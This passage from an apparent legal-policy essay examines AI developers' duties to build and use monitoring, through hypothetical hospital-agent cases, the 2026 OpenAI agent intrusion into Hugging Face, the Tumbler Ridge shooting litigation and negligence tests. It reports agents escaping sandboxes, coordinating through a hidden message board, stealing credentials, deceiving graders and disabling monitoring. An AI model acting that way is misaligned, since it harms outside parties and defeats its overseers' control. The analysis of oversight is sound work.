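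The US Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, as revised in September 2024, guides prosecutors who are deciding whether to charge a company and what penalty to seek. They ask whether the company's programme for preventing misconduct is well designed, whether it has enough resources and authority to work, and whether it works in practice. The first two questions are mainly about capacity, and the third is mainly about use.

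Under the guidance, prosecutors should also look for an imbalance between the technology a company uses to pursue business and that it uses to detect risks. A developer whose sales team had better data on customers than its safety team did would find this imbalance hard to defend. But the guidance does not treat every offence as proof that the programme failed, and prosecutors consider whether the company has improved since. It guides their discretion and does not itself oblige a company to have a programme or entitle victims to compensation.

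### Five kinds of case

Separating capacity from use helps identify what a developer did wrong and how to correct it. Suppose an agent that looks after hospitals' computer systems deletes one hospital's patient records and backups while trying to free up storage space. Whether the agent's developer breached a duty depends on what the developer did beforehand.

The developer may never have built the capacity to prevent the accident. If it kept no logs of its agents' actions and had nobody to test whether they would delete files without permission, it breached the duty to have capacity. An inspector could have proved this before the accident from staff lists, budgets and the missing logs. The right remedy is an order to build what is missing by a fixed date and to keep the agent out of hospitals until then, because a fine alone would let a rich developer pay and carry on.

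Alternatively, the developer built a good monitor but did not apply it to the agents that posed the risk. It monitored agents that worked for online shops but not those that worked for hospitals, because the sales team had promised hospitals a faster service. This breaches the duty of diligent use. Investigators can prove it by comparing the developer's own risk assessment with its records of which agents it monitored and when. The developer needs to extend its existing monitor to the hospital agents and require a named person to approve any exemption.

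The developer also can't defend itself by saying that no hospital asked for monitoring. Varga quotes the *Mead* decision of 1930, in which a US–Mexican claims commission held that the authorities' duty to police a community should not depend on requests from its members. This argument is even stronger for AI agents, because a hospital may have no way to see what the agent is doing.

Misjudged alerts are harder to classify. Suppose that two weeks before the accident, the monitor flags that the agent has removed a folder of test files without asking. A reviewer decides this was routine tidying and closes the alert. If a competent reviewer could reasonably have agreed, the developer has breached neither duty. If the reviewer never opened the log, the developer has failed to use its capacity diligently. But if she had only forty seconds for each alert because there were too few reviewers, the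 main fault is a lack of capacity. A shortage of reviewers' time was also behind the wrongly dismissed flags at Anthropic in the spring of 2026.

The evidence should include what the reviewer saw, how long she spent on the alert and how her colleagues handled similar ones. An investigator who knows about the deleted records will probably find the alert more alarming than it looked at the time. A fairer test would mix the alert with ordinary ones and give them all to qualified reviewers who know nothing about the accident. Depending on the cause, the developer might need to train its reviewers, hire more of them or require a second opinion when an agent has the power to delete records.

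Now suppose the reviewer recognises the danger and asks for the hospital agents to be suspended, but a senior manager overrules her because a large contract is up for renewal that week. This is usually the most serious breach of the duty of diligent use, because the developer knew of the danger. Emails and minutes can prove what the manager knew and why he refused. Heavy penalties make sense here, including punitive damages if the hospital sues. The developer should let safety staff suspend an agent on their own authority and require anyone who reverses the decision to give written reasons.

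But overruling a safety recommendation is sometimes justified. Switching off the agent might have left the hospital with nobody to run its systems that night. A manager who weighed this danger, restricted the agent's power to delete files and arranged for a person to take over in the morning may have acted reasonably. Capacity includes authority, so if safety staff could not reach anyone with the authority to stop the agent, the developer also lacked capacity.

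Finally, the developer may have met both duties. It had tested the agent for unauthorised deletions, the monitor raised an alarm within a minute, and staff stopped the agent soon afterwards, but the agent had already deleted some records. The developer's best evidence is the logs and test results from before the accident, because anything it writes afterwards may be self-serving. A penalty for lack of care would be wrong, although the developer should report what happened and add the failure to its tests. A repeat next year will be much harder to call unforeseeable. The hospital may still need compensation, which could come through insurance or a strict liability rule, which applies regardless of fault.

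### Building too little on purpose

The incentive not to test extends to monitoring, and a developer might deliberately limit its monitoring so that it has fewer alerts to answer. Suppose two developers each run agents that would produce 400 alerts a week under full monitoring. One monitors all of its agents and reviews 340 of the alerts in time. The other monitors a random 5% of its agents, receives about 20 alerts and reviews them all. The second developer can report a review rate of 100%, compared with 85% for the first, even though it has seen only about 5% of the alerts that full monitoring would have produced.

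A duty of diligent use alone would reward the second developer. The law on states already has this problem. According to *The standard of ‘due diligence’ as a result of interchange between LOAC*, a state is responsible for a failure of due diligence only if it had the means to prevent or punish the wrong and knew, or should have known, of the risk. Bastin, in an Oxford doctoral thesis on states' failures to act, also looks to evidence of knowledge and capacity. Besson traces both conditions to the principle that nobody can have a duty to do what they are unable to do.

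The second developer could use both conditions as excuses by saying it did not know what its unmonitored agents were doing and had no means of stopping them. Constructive knowledge can defeat only the first excuse. To defeat the second, the law needs a separate duty to have capacity, under which the developer is judged by the means it should have had. International law makes some allowance for states too poor to do more, but a developer that could afford more monitoring and chose not to have it has a much weaker claim to such an allowance.

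This developer's directors would probably not be liable under *Caremark*, because the developer has a monitoring system and its staff review the alerts. That would change if emails showed that the directors had kept the system small to avoid learning of problems. Negligence law suits the case better, because a court can treat the decision to monitor so little as careless in itself, though the plaintiff would still have to prove injury and causation.

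A low number of alerts does not prove that a developer is avoiding them. The developer may be checking a random sample, which is a reasonable way to learn about a large group, or it may have made its monitor less sensitive because false alarms were overwhelming reviewers. It matters whether the developer checked what the less sensitive monitor was missing, and whether it used the time this saved reviewers to examine its riskiest agents. A developer that says it has too few staff to watch ten thousand agents could also have run fewer, since it chose that number itself.

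Lawmakers therefore need to set the penalties for the two breaches together. If ignoring an alert costs a developer $10 million and having no monitor costs it $1 million, the cheapest way to avoid the larger penalty is to have no monitor. Ignoring a known danger is usually worse than failing to look for one, so a higher penalty for it is often fair. But a developer that deliberately avoided receiving alerts should pay at least as much as one that ignored them, and both should pay more than one that read an alert carefully and misjudged it.

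## Two cases in which warnings came before the harm

OpenAI faces lawsuits over two incidents in which it had some warning before other people came to harm. In February 2026, a ChatGPT user whose account it had banned eight months earlier killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. In July 2026, agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had monitoring in both cases, so the main dispute is about how well it used that monitoring. The evidence on Hugging Face is much better, because OpenAI has published a detailed account of the incident. Many of the claims about the Tumbler Ridge warnings come from people suing the company.

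### The warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

Most of the agents involved were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it ran the test without the filters that normally block hacking, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in a sandbox, a sealed environment that should have kept them off the internet. However, they could reach an internal server that supplied software, and many of them shared a login for it.

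The trouble began in training, before the ExploitGym runs. On May 8, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files it couldn't reach. It tried to get onto the internet through the software server and failed. On May 12, another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own, and the server became a message board. By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and found some cases of forbidden internet access.

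On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the server. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about scanning on the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server as a message board and a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents kept the server so busy that it failed late on July 4. After an alert on July 5, responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. They took it offline, built a replacement, withdrew the shared login and blocked the flaws they had found. But the incident response leaders still did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

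Early on July 8, agents reached the internet again, and later that day they set up a new message board. This time they used a different, previously unknown flaw in the server. Online, they found publicly visible, working logins belonging to Hugging Face users. They were looking for the answers to the test, and between July 11 and 13 they combined these logins with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. They ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private collections of its source code.

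Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 19, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about agents attacking its internal systems, and responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. On July 20, the responders found Hugging Face logins among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in.

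### Where OpenAI's response failed

None of the five kinds of case described earlier fits the whole sequence, because OpenAI responded differently to each warning.

The team that noticed forbidden internet access in May found what monitoring is meant to find. The responders in June saw the message board too. Yet the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about it. As at Blue Bell, people in the company had the information, but it did not reach those who needed it. This was a failure of diligent use if staff had a clear route for reporting such behaviour and didn't use it, and a lack of capacity if they had no such route. OpenAI has since decided to add a procedure for misbehaving models to its incident response plan and to specify who may pause a test, which suggests that the route was at best unclear.

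The June 27 decision to let the run continue looks like a misjudgment of the alert. Staff had investigated the alert and identified the right source, and they may have thought that scanning a network was normal in a hacking test. But the agents were scanning OpenAI's research network, and responders had seen them using the server to reach beyond their sandboxes, which should have raised doubts about whether the sandboxes were working. OpenAI doesn't explain the advice to continue. If the responders knew what the other team had seen in May, letting the run continue was probably careless; otherwise, more of the blame belongs to the company for failing to tell them.

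The decision to resume testing on July 7 is harder to defend. By then, OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over an internal server. Its responders repaired the flaws, as a security team normally would after a break-in. But ExploitGym measures how well agents find and exploit flaws, so OpenAI could have foreseen that they would find another. It could have waited until it understood why the agents were trying to get out, or run the tests with no connection to the server. After the intrusion, it removed the server from that research environment. American courts generally don't accept later repairs as proof of carelessness, partly because doing so might discourage companies from making them. A plaintiff can still use them to show that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it.

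The main problem during the intrusion itself was that OpenAI had not applied its monitoring where the risk was. It already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but it had used them mainly on the coding agents that help its staff and much less on research tests. OpenAI says the current version of its monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

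OpenAI also tested safeguards from Codex, its coding product. One safeguard uses a second model to review risky actions before the agent can take them. In preliminary experiments, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. When agents took ExploitGym with Codex's usual software and instructions, their tendency to break into systems outside the test fell to less than 1% of what it was in the research setting.

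OpenAI ran these experiments after it knew what to look for, and it does not report how often the safeguards would have raised false alarms. Some of the safeguards would also have been little use in a hacking test. The filters that OpenAI applies to customers would have flagged the agents' ordinary work on ExploitGym, which consists of hacking, so their alerts couldn't have shown when an agent had escaped. OpenAI had a good reason to remove filters that block hacking, but that reason doesn't apply to a monitor that doesn't block anything. Running the most dangerous tests without such a monitor is probably the clearest failure of diligent use in the record.

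OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Some evidence supports this. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. But an agent with an impossible task had attacked the server on May 8, and agents had started leaving messages four days later.

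OpenAI also reviewed old training records and found that cheating had become more common during training. In their written reasoning, the models were "highly explicit" about trying to deceive the automated graders. Hindsight made the behaviour easier to recognise, but OpenAI had been reading its models' reasoning for years, so the danger was closer to the knowable risks in *Borel* than to the unknowable ones excused under *Anderson*.

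### What OpenAI changed

On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven most of the intrusion. It then extended chain-of-thought monitoring to the training and evaluation of its frontier models, and it aims to cover every model connected to tools. It also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something concerning. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and they can end the experiment. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on tools to halt a whole class of tests at once, and on a way to end a test if nobody answers the page.

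The rule on pausing is probably the most important change. On June 27, the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, if the alert had been classed as serious, staff would have had to pause the run unless they could show that nothing was wrong. A faster response would also have helped on July 19, when agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's own systems in the hours between the alert and the shutdown.

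Several of these measures were still goals or under development when OpenAI described them. Monitoring can also fail if the monitored models can interfere with it. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A developer that relies on monitoring therefore has to test whether its agents can switch it off.

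### California's lawsuit

On November 16, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in a San Francisco court. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Both let the state sue on the public's behalf, so it doesn't have to wait for Hugging Face or any other victim to bring a negligence claim.

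Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. In the weeks before the attack, he alleges, it "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says that OpenAI broke its internal policies. He also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by promising robust monitoring and secure sandboxes. If that claim succeeds, a developer could be liable for overstating its monitoring, whether or not the law required that monitoring, and developers might respond by promising less.

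Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But according to OpenAI's report, the company's own security tool raised the alert on July 19, and its staff contacted Hugging Face the next day. By that account, OpenAI's monitoring did eventually work, though the alert was about a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. None of the alerts that OpenAI describes came from the intrusion into Hugging Face while it was happening.

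The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta alleges that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The total is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the incidents were, what counted as losing control and how many tests OpenAI ran. Any incidents that OpenAI knew about before July would have made the Hugging Face attack more foreseeable, while any that it found only afterwards are better evidence of gaps in its monitoring.

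California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. The court could count violations differently, for instance by the number of customers misled. Still, the orders would probably affect OpenAI more than the penalties.

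OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation and answered his subpoenas mostly with public material. The argument about other labs could help OpenAI if it took the same precautions as careful competitors, but it could also hurt the company, because OpenAI should have prepared for a challenge that every lab had identified.

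The suit is at an early stage, and no court has ruled on these allegations. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta repeated his criticism in a late-November newsletter, writing that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags".

### The account behind the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had described scenarios involving gun violence. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. She then opened a second account. On February 10, 2026, she killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. OpenAI says it discovered the second account only after the shooting. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler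 Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. He may not have been admitting fault, since people can regret a decision that was reasonable when they made it.

The two sides disagree about how OpenAI made that decision. The plaintiffs allege that its investigators judged the conversations to be a credible threat against real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). According to Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), they also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. They make the claim about Lehane's own role "on information and belief", meaning they believe it but don't claim to know it first-hand.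 Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI gave its reputation more weight than the danger.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. He told Bond that the investigators report to him and that political and public relations factors played no part. Lehane is not a defendant.

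Kwon's statement is about who made the decision and why, and it does not settle whether the investigators recommended going to the police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), a blog post based largely on TechCrunch's reporting, cites an earlier *Wall Street Journal* report that staff debated alerting the police and decided against it. If managers overruled a recommendation to go to the police because they wanted to protect the company's image, this was the most serious kind of failure to use monitoring diligently. But if the responsible staff weighed the evidence and thought it too weak, at worst they misjudged an alert. Messages and notes from June 2025 should show which is closer to the truth.

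Even a manager who overruled the investigators might have had a good reason. In 2026, OpenAI said it notifies the police when conversations show an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". A threat can be credible without seeming imminent, and in June 2025 the shooting was eight months away.

The second account raises a separate problem, because a ban does little if the user can sign up again. OpenAI may have had no way to recognise people it had banned over possible violence, or it may have had one that it didn't apply to her. She may also have got past a reasonable check, for example by using a new email address and device. Stricter identity checks would catch more banned users who return, but every other user would have to give up some privacy.

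OpenAI says that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. If so, the model's safeguards seem to have often worked within a single exchange. However, a monitor should easily notice a user who has received hundreds of refusals. If many of the refusals were on the second account, they weaken OpenAI's position on monitoring, although they still help its defence of the chatbot.

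### Whether OpenAI had to warn anyone

Families and victims filed seven suits in April, and 30 more plaintiffs sued in September, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. In The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026), British Columbia's premier, David Eby, attributes the September suits to OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports that the province has also sued, and that it too alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected a staff recommendation to notify the police.

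OpenAI wants the federal court in California to dismiss the cases or leave them to Canadian courts. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reported dozens of motions to dismiss in September, and the arguments in a further motion became public in December. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled on December 3 that court filings quoting the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT must be made public with only narrow redactions. She left the question of the complete chat logs for later and did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

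OpenAI's main legal argument is that it had no duty to tell the police. Bot Mutiny reports that the company denies having the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. In California, that duty goes back to *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The state's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten. This is an exception to the usual rule that people don't have to protect strangers from someone else's violence.

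The comparison with a therapist is imperfect. A therapist knows her patients and is trained to judge how dangerous they are, whereas OpenAI's staff have met almost none of its users. But OpenAI employs people to investigate threats, and in this case it had already found the conversations worrying enough to ban the account.

The plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooter, an argument that doesn't depend on the comparison. The magazine *Mother Jones* has reported that ChatGPT advised her on how to get around its own safeguards. If the chatbot made the attack more likely, OpenAI would have helped to create a danger, and the ordinary duty of reasonable care could apply. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively and disputes their claim that updates in autumn 2025 made violent content easier to get. It says the shooter complained about the new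 version, said she would use another company's model, and then used ChatGPT over 90% less.

The plaintiffs would still have to prove that a report in June 2025 would have prevented a shooting the following February, which depends on what the police would have done with the report. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) summarises OpenAI's argument that much of the evidence on causation is in British Columbia, along with the police officers, mental health providers and school officials involved. A court could relax the burden of proof, as in the case of the sailor lost overboard. But a ship's captain could have attempted the rescue himself, whereas OpenAI could only have warned others and relied on them to act.

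If the court finds that OpenAI had no duty to warn, the plaintiffs' case on monitoring will be much weaker, no matter how OpenAI made its decision. Under negligence law, a developer could then pay for an excellent system for detecting planned attacks and keep the results to itself. Legislatures could close that gap by requiring developers to report certain threats. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told Bond that incidents like this one show the risk of leaving companies to regulate themselves.

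### Hindsight and false alarms

As in the hospital example, knowing the outcome makes the earlier warnings look more alarming. OpenAI accepts, "with the benefit of hindsight", that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response to its agents. A fair judgement also requires information about warnings that were not followed by harm. For the June 27 alert, an investigator would want to know how many similar alerts responders had seen that month and how many were harmless. For Tumbler Ridge, it would help to know how many other accounts OpenAI had flagged for violence and how many it had reported.

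Even a very accurate system can produce mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. An automated system flags 90 of them, along with one in every thousand other users, or about 100,000 people. Reviewers read the flagged conversations and refer 90% of the planners and 1% of the others to the police. The police would receive about 1,080 names, but only 81 of those people would be planning an attack.

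These numbers are invented, and the police might well think it worth reading thirteen reports to find one attacker. But some of the other twelve people would be novelists or teenagers in distress, and a visit from armed officers could do them serious harm. A developer can reduce that risk by asking a threat assessment specialist for a second opinion, or by watching an account more closely before deciding whether to report it. Banning the account instead of reporting it can leave the developer knowing less about the person than before.

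Mistakenly stopping an internal test does much less harm. The developer loses some computing time and annoys its researchers, but nobody outside the company suffers. Developers should therefore be willing to stop their own agents on much weaker evidence than they would need to report a user to the police. For this reason, and on the undisputed facts alone, OpenAI's decision to resume testing on July 7 looks worse than its decision not to call the police in June 2025.

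False alarms could also undermine OpenAI's new rule on pausing tests. If nearly every overnight alert is false, staff may start looking for quick reasons to dismiss alerts, much as Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed correct flags. OpenAI can guard against this by tracking how often its alerts are false and checking a sample of those that staff dismiss.

### Whether more money would have helped

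A larger budget probably would not have prevented either incident. OpenAI had chain-of-thought monitors before the intrusion and extended them to research tests within weeks of discovering it. The extra monitoring uses computing power, but OpenAI evidently had enough. Money might have helped more with the tools for stopping tests quickly, which OpenAI was still building after the intrusion, but a company with its resources will find it hard to argue that it could not have built them sooner.

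In the Tumbler Ridge case, both sides agree that staff looked at the account and considered what to do, so a shortage of reviewers was probably not why OpenAI didn't call the police. Review on this scale also need not be very expensive. In the invented example, ten minutes on each of the 100,000 flagged accounts would occupy about ten people for a year. Recognising a banned user who returns might need more investment, although it is unclear whether money was the obstacle there.

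Both cases came to light as failures to act on warnings because OpenAI had enough monitoring to produce warnings. If a developer had no monitoring, the same accident might have looked like bad luck, because there would have been no alerts to ignore. The two cases therefore do not show that AI developers generally have enough capacity and only need to use it better.

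## What an obligation should be proportionate to

A court or regulator needs a standard for deciding whether a developer has enough capacity. Laws and guidance often say only that precautions should be "proportionate", which can mean in proportion to the risk, to the burden of the precaution or to the developer's resources. A start-up with thirty employees might release a model that is as good at hacking as one from a company worth a trillion dollars. If the obligation depends on risk, both companies must monitor their models equally closely, but if it depends on resources, the start-up may do much less. If it also depends on burden, a check that takes a few seconds may be required even against a small risk, while one that delays every release by a year may not be.

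American negligence law usually weighs the risk against the cost of preventing it and ignores what the defendant can afford. British safety law also weighs risk against cost but gives more weight to the risk. English courts have considered a defendant's means mainly when the defendant did not create the danger.

### The Hand formula

The best-known method of weighing risk against cost comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), in which the Second Circuit, a US federal appeals court, ruled on the sinking of a barge in New York harbour. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke away from her pier after men from a tug had carelessly adjusted her ropes. She drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her hull. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking. The bargee, whose job was to look after her, had gone ashore the previous evening.

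Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for her sinking. He wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break loose (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who fails to take a precaution is at fault if

B < P × L

Hand put no figures into the formula. He observed that the danger is greater in a storm, or in a crowded harbour where tugs constantly move barges. He also recognised a real burden, since a barge must not be "the bargee's prison". The court held only that somebody should have been aboard during working hours in daylight. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking, but it recovered the collision damage in full because the bargee could not have prevented the collision.

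The absent bargee was in effect an absent monitor, and the court required monitoring only when the danger was high. A developer might similarly have human reviewers on duty while its agents take hacking tests, and rely on automated checks while the agents edit spreadsheets. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains the old tugboat case about radios in much the same way, comparing the price of a working radio with the value of the cargo lost without one.

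Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so P has to be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of harm. If a lock cuts the yearly chance of a $10,000 burglary from 3% to 1%, it prevents an average loss of $200 a year, so it is worth having if it costs less than $200 a year.

The burden can include more than the defendant's own spending. A filter that stops criminals from using a model to hack may also stop people who are trying to fix security flaws. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to other kinds of liability partly because it is more sensitive to the benefits that a risky activity brings to outsiders. A developer can therefore argue that a precaution would burden its users too much. It can't use the formula to argue that it is short of money, because the formula doesn't include the defendant's wealth.

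### The British test

British safety law often requires organisations to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The leading case on that phrase, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), concerned the roof and sides of a road in a mine. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) explains that an Act of 1911 required mine owners to make every such road secure. An owner who failed to do so was liable unless they could prove that preventing the failure had not been reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner is excused only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

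This test is harder on defendants than Hand's. The owner has to prove the disproportion, whereas in a negligence case the injured person normally has to prove carelessness. The law can also require a precaution that costs more than the harm it prevents.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives its staff two easy examples in *ALARP "at a glance"* (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable"). Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate.

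For harder cases, HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* recommends dividing the cost of a measure by its benefit. If the result is above the "disproportion factor", the company can decide against the measure. HSE has no formula for this factor, but its nuclear safety staff start from figures HSE gave the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. These were up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. A measure against a high risk to the public could therefore cost up to ten times its benefit and still be compulsory.

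According to HSE's guidance, a company's ability to afford a measure is "not a legitimate factor". HSE wants a level playing field, so it tells its inspectors to disregard a company's size and finances. The company can count what it costs to install, run and maintain the measure, and any productivity lost as a direct result, but it must subtract whatever the measure saves. A developer could count the delay that monitoring causes to its own work, but not the fact that it has only six months' cash left.

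HSE's guidance is only its interpretation of the law, and the courts have final authority. The trade publication SHP says that the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 does not define "reasonably practicable" and that the case law is unclear. The Act may still matter to some AI developers. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Act's general duties in relation to AI for safety-critical uses, such as self-driving cars and medical diagnosis. But the Act covers health, safety and welfare, so it would be little help against an AI agent that only stole money.

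HSE usually judges a company by recognised good practice, which avoids working out costs and benefits afresh each time. Ryan and colleagues find little consensus on good practice for making machine learning safe, so this shortcut is less useful for AI. When a new technology has no established good practice, HSE goes back to comparing the risk with the sacrifice needed to reduce it.

### Dangers that the defendant did not create

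Courts do consider a defendant's means in some English disputes between neighbours. The rule comes from *Goldman v Hargrave* (1966), an appeal from Western Australia decided by the Privy Council in London. In February 1961, lightning set fire to a redgum tree on Allan Goldman's land. He cleared the ground around it and sprayed the area with water, and the next day the tree came down. He could then have put the fire out with more water, but he left it to burn out. Three days later the wind rose and carried the fire onto his neighbours' land.

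Goldman lost because he could have put out the fire with little effort and at no expense. But Lord Wilberforce also said that the law should require of a landowner only what is reasonable in his individual circumstances, because the hazard was "thrust upon him through no seeking or fault of his own". An owner who lacks the money or strength to deal with it might meet his duty by doing what he can and promptly asking his neighbour for help with the rest.

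The English Court of Appeal adopted this approach in *Leakey v National Trust*, a 1979 decision about a mound of earth that slipped onto neighbouring land. Lord Justice Megaw said that courts should assess the parties' means broadly, without examining their finances in detail.

Later cases limit how much a party's means can affect its duty. In *Abbahall Ltd v Smee* (2002), decided by the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, Elizabeth Smee had let the roof of her London flat decay until water leaked into the business premises below. The court agreed that she had to do only what was reasonable in all the circumstances, but Estates Gazette reports that it made her pay half the repair costs and refused to adjust the shares to the parties' finances. In another case, Estates Gazette reports, the court accepted that a public authority with large resources also has many competing demands on them,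 but still upheld the standard of care that the trial judge had imposed.

A frontier developer cannot easily compare itself to the landowner in *Goldman v Hargrave*, whose tree caught fire when lightning struck it, because the developer chose to train its model and hopes to profit from it. The comparison better fits a small web-hosting company that finds a developer's escaped agent running on its servers. That company did nothing to create the agent and may not know how to contain it. If it disconnects the affected servers and promptly warns the developer, it has probably done enough.

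### A worked example

Suppose criminals could use a model to shut down hospitals across a country, causing deaths and damage equivalent to a $5 billion loss. Without monitoring, the chance of this happening is 1% a year. Monitoring costs $20 million a year and cuts the chance to 0.5%. It therefore reduces the expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss, by $25 million a year, from $50 million to $25 million.

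Two developers each offer a model that poses the same risk, and monitoring would cost each of them $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of annual revenue for the developer that takes in $20 billion, but two-thirds for the one that takes in $30 million.

Under the Hand formula, both developers have to monitor, because the $20 million cost is less than the $25 million benefit. They also have to monitor under the British test, since a cost of 0.8 times the benefit is not disproportionate. If a court applied the *Goldman* standard, the rich developer would have to monitor, but the poor one could probably do less. It might monitor only its riskiest customers and ask the hospitals or the government to help pay for the rest.

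Now suppose that monitoring costs $40 million and works no better than before. Under the Hand formula, both developers could go without it, because it costs $15 million more than the loss it averts. Under the British test, they probably couldn't, because the cost is only 1.6 times the benefit, which is below even the lowest of HSE's starting figures. With a disproportion factor of 2, each developer would have to pay up to $50 million, and with a factor of 10, up to $250 million. The poor developer could not pay $40 million out of its revenue, so it would have to raise the money elsewhere or keep the model off the market.

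The *Goldman* standard does not make clear whether the rich developer must pay for the monitoring at this price. The developer could easily afford it, but Lord Wilberforce did not say that a rich owner must spend more on a precaution than it is worth. The poor developer would almost certainly not have to pay the full amount.

| Test | Monitoring costs $20 million | Monitoring costs $40 million |
|---|---|---|
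| Hand formula | Both developers must pay | Neither must pay |
| British test | Both must pay | Both must probably pay |
| *Goldman* standard, if it applied | The rich developer must pay; the poor one can probably do less | Unclear for the rich developer; the poor one can do less |

Only the *Goldman* standard distinguishes between the two developers, and it was not designed for people who create a danger themselves.

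### Using the tests when the numbers are uncertain

Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe to within half a percentage point. If monitoring cut the yearly chance of the attack from 0.2% to 0.1%, it would avert $5 million in expected harm, and the Hand formula would not require even the $20 million version. If it cut the chance from 4% to 2%, it would avert $100 million, and the formula would require the $40 million version too. HSE advises companies to repeat their calculations with different assumptions, and notes that uncertainty is generally greatest for rare events with severe consequences.

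Evaluation can reduce uncertainty about the size of a risk, but where uncertainty remains, the burden of proof matters a great deal. Under the British test, a developer must take a precaution unless it can show that the precaution is grossly disproportionate to the risk, so a developer that can't show the risk is small must take it. In an American negligence case, the same uncertainty may help the developer, because the injured person has to persuade the jury that the precaution was worth its cost.

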